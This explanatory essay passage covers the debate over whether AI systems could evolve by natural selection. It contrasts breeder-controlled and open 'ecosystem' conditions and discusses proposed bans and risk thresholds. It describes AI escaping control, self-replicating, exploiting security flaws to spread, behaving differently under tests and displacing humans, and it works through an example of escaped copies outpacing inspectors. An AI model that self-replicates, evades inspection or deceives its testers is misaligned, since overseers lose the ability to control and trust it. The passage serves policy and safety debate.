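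The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domestic dogs meet them too. Breeders often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, so many breeds became gentle and obedient. What evolves depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. At present, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that AI is safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want dangerous machines. They think the serious danger would come if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human control.

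Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Aircraft designs, for example, improve partly because engineers understand aerodynamics, and AI developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals. Boudry and Friederich expect the same of an AI that improves itself. Because it would choose its new features with foresight, they see no reason to think that its evolution would be more "blind" than evolution under human breeders, or that it would lead to selfishness for that reason.

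This is a good argument about changes within a single lineage, but a self-modifying mind does not choose which of its rivals survive. However carefully it plans, its share will shrink if another lineage grows faster. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that guiding selection matters more than guiding the variation it acts on. Unlike a dog breeder, who controls both for the whole kennel, a self-modifying mind controls them only for its own successors.

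### Breeders and open ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *PNAS*. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" conditions, in which humans set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. They are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders can keep control.

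*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each escaped program makes 50 copies a day and then stops running, and inspectors delete 99 per cent of the copies. On average, half a copy survives per program, so the programs soon die out. But if inspectors miss 4 per cent of some variant's copies, two survive on average. That variant doubles every day, so a single copy becomes a billion in a month.

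Another reason is that developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive people and escape. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits, such as meat or wool, that did not make them harder to control. An AI would not need superhuman intelligence to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing and deliberate design make natural selection a poorer explanation of how AI changes, while Müller and colleagues think that these features would make evolution faster and more dangerous. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and replicate, then find code that provided them. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire resistance genes from other species rather than through mutation. Both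 views can be right, because design may explain where a trait came from while selection explains why it spread.

Hendrycks's argument implies that minds that choose their own changes will drift towards selfishness wherever they compete. Boudry and Friederich predict that the result will depend on the minds' goals, unless the minds start reproducing freely and competing in a truly Darwinian way. Müller and colleagues expect minds that escape human control to adapt faster than any organism and eventually to take resources that humans need. All three accounts allow for displacement once people lose control, so they disagree mainly about how likely that loss is.

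Boudry thinks this is still a distant prospect. He wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He repeated his criticisms in *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or spread to other computers by exploiting security flaws. They also warned that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic faults.

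In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes. The comparison is less reassuring because an AI, unlike a dog, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Boudry also argued that current language models have nothing to gain from deceiving people, because successful deception does not affect how many copies of them will exist. This is a reason to doubt that they evolved to deceive, but a model could still learn deception from human writing. A reader replied that agents running OpenAI models had already broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

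They agree more about what to do. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects people would need obedient AIs to hunt down any that escaped. Such a ban would face the difficulty Bostrom described, since a country that ignored it might gain an advantage over those that obeyed it.

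Regulators would also need to know when an AI system had become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether it can create new instances of itself, produce variations and pass on lasting changes, whether it faces selection, and whether it can act on the outside world through tools such as web browsers or cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine would meet several of these tests, although its researchers still control which agents leave descendants. Rana and Singh would forbid AI systems to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to record each system's ancestry.
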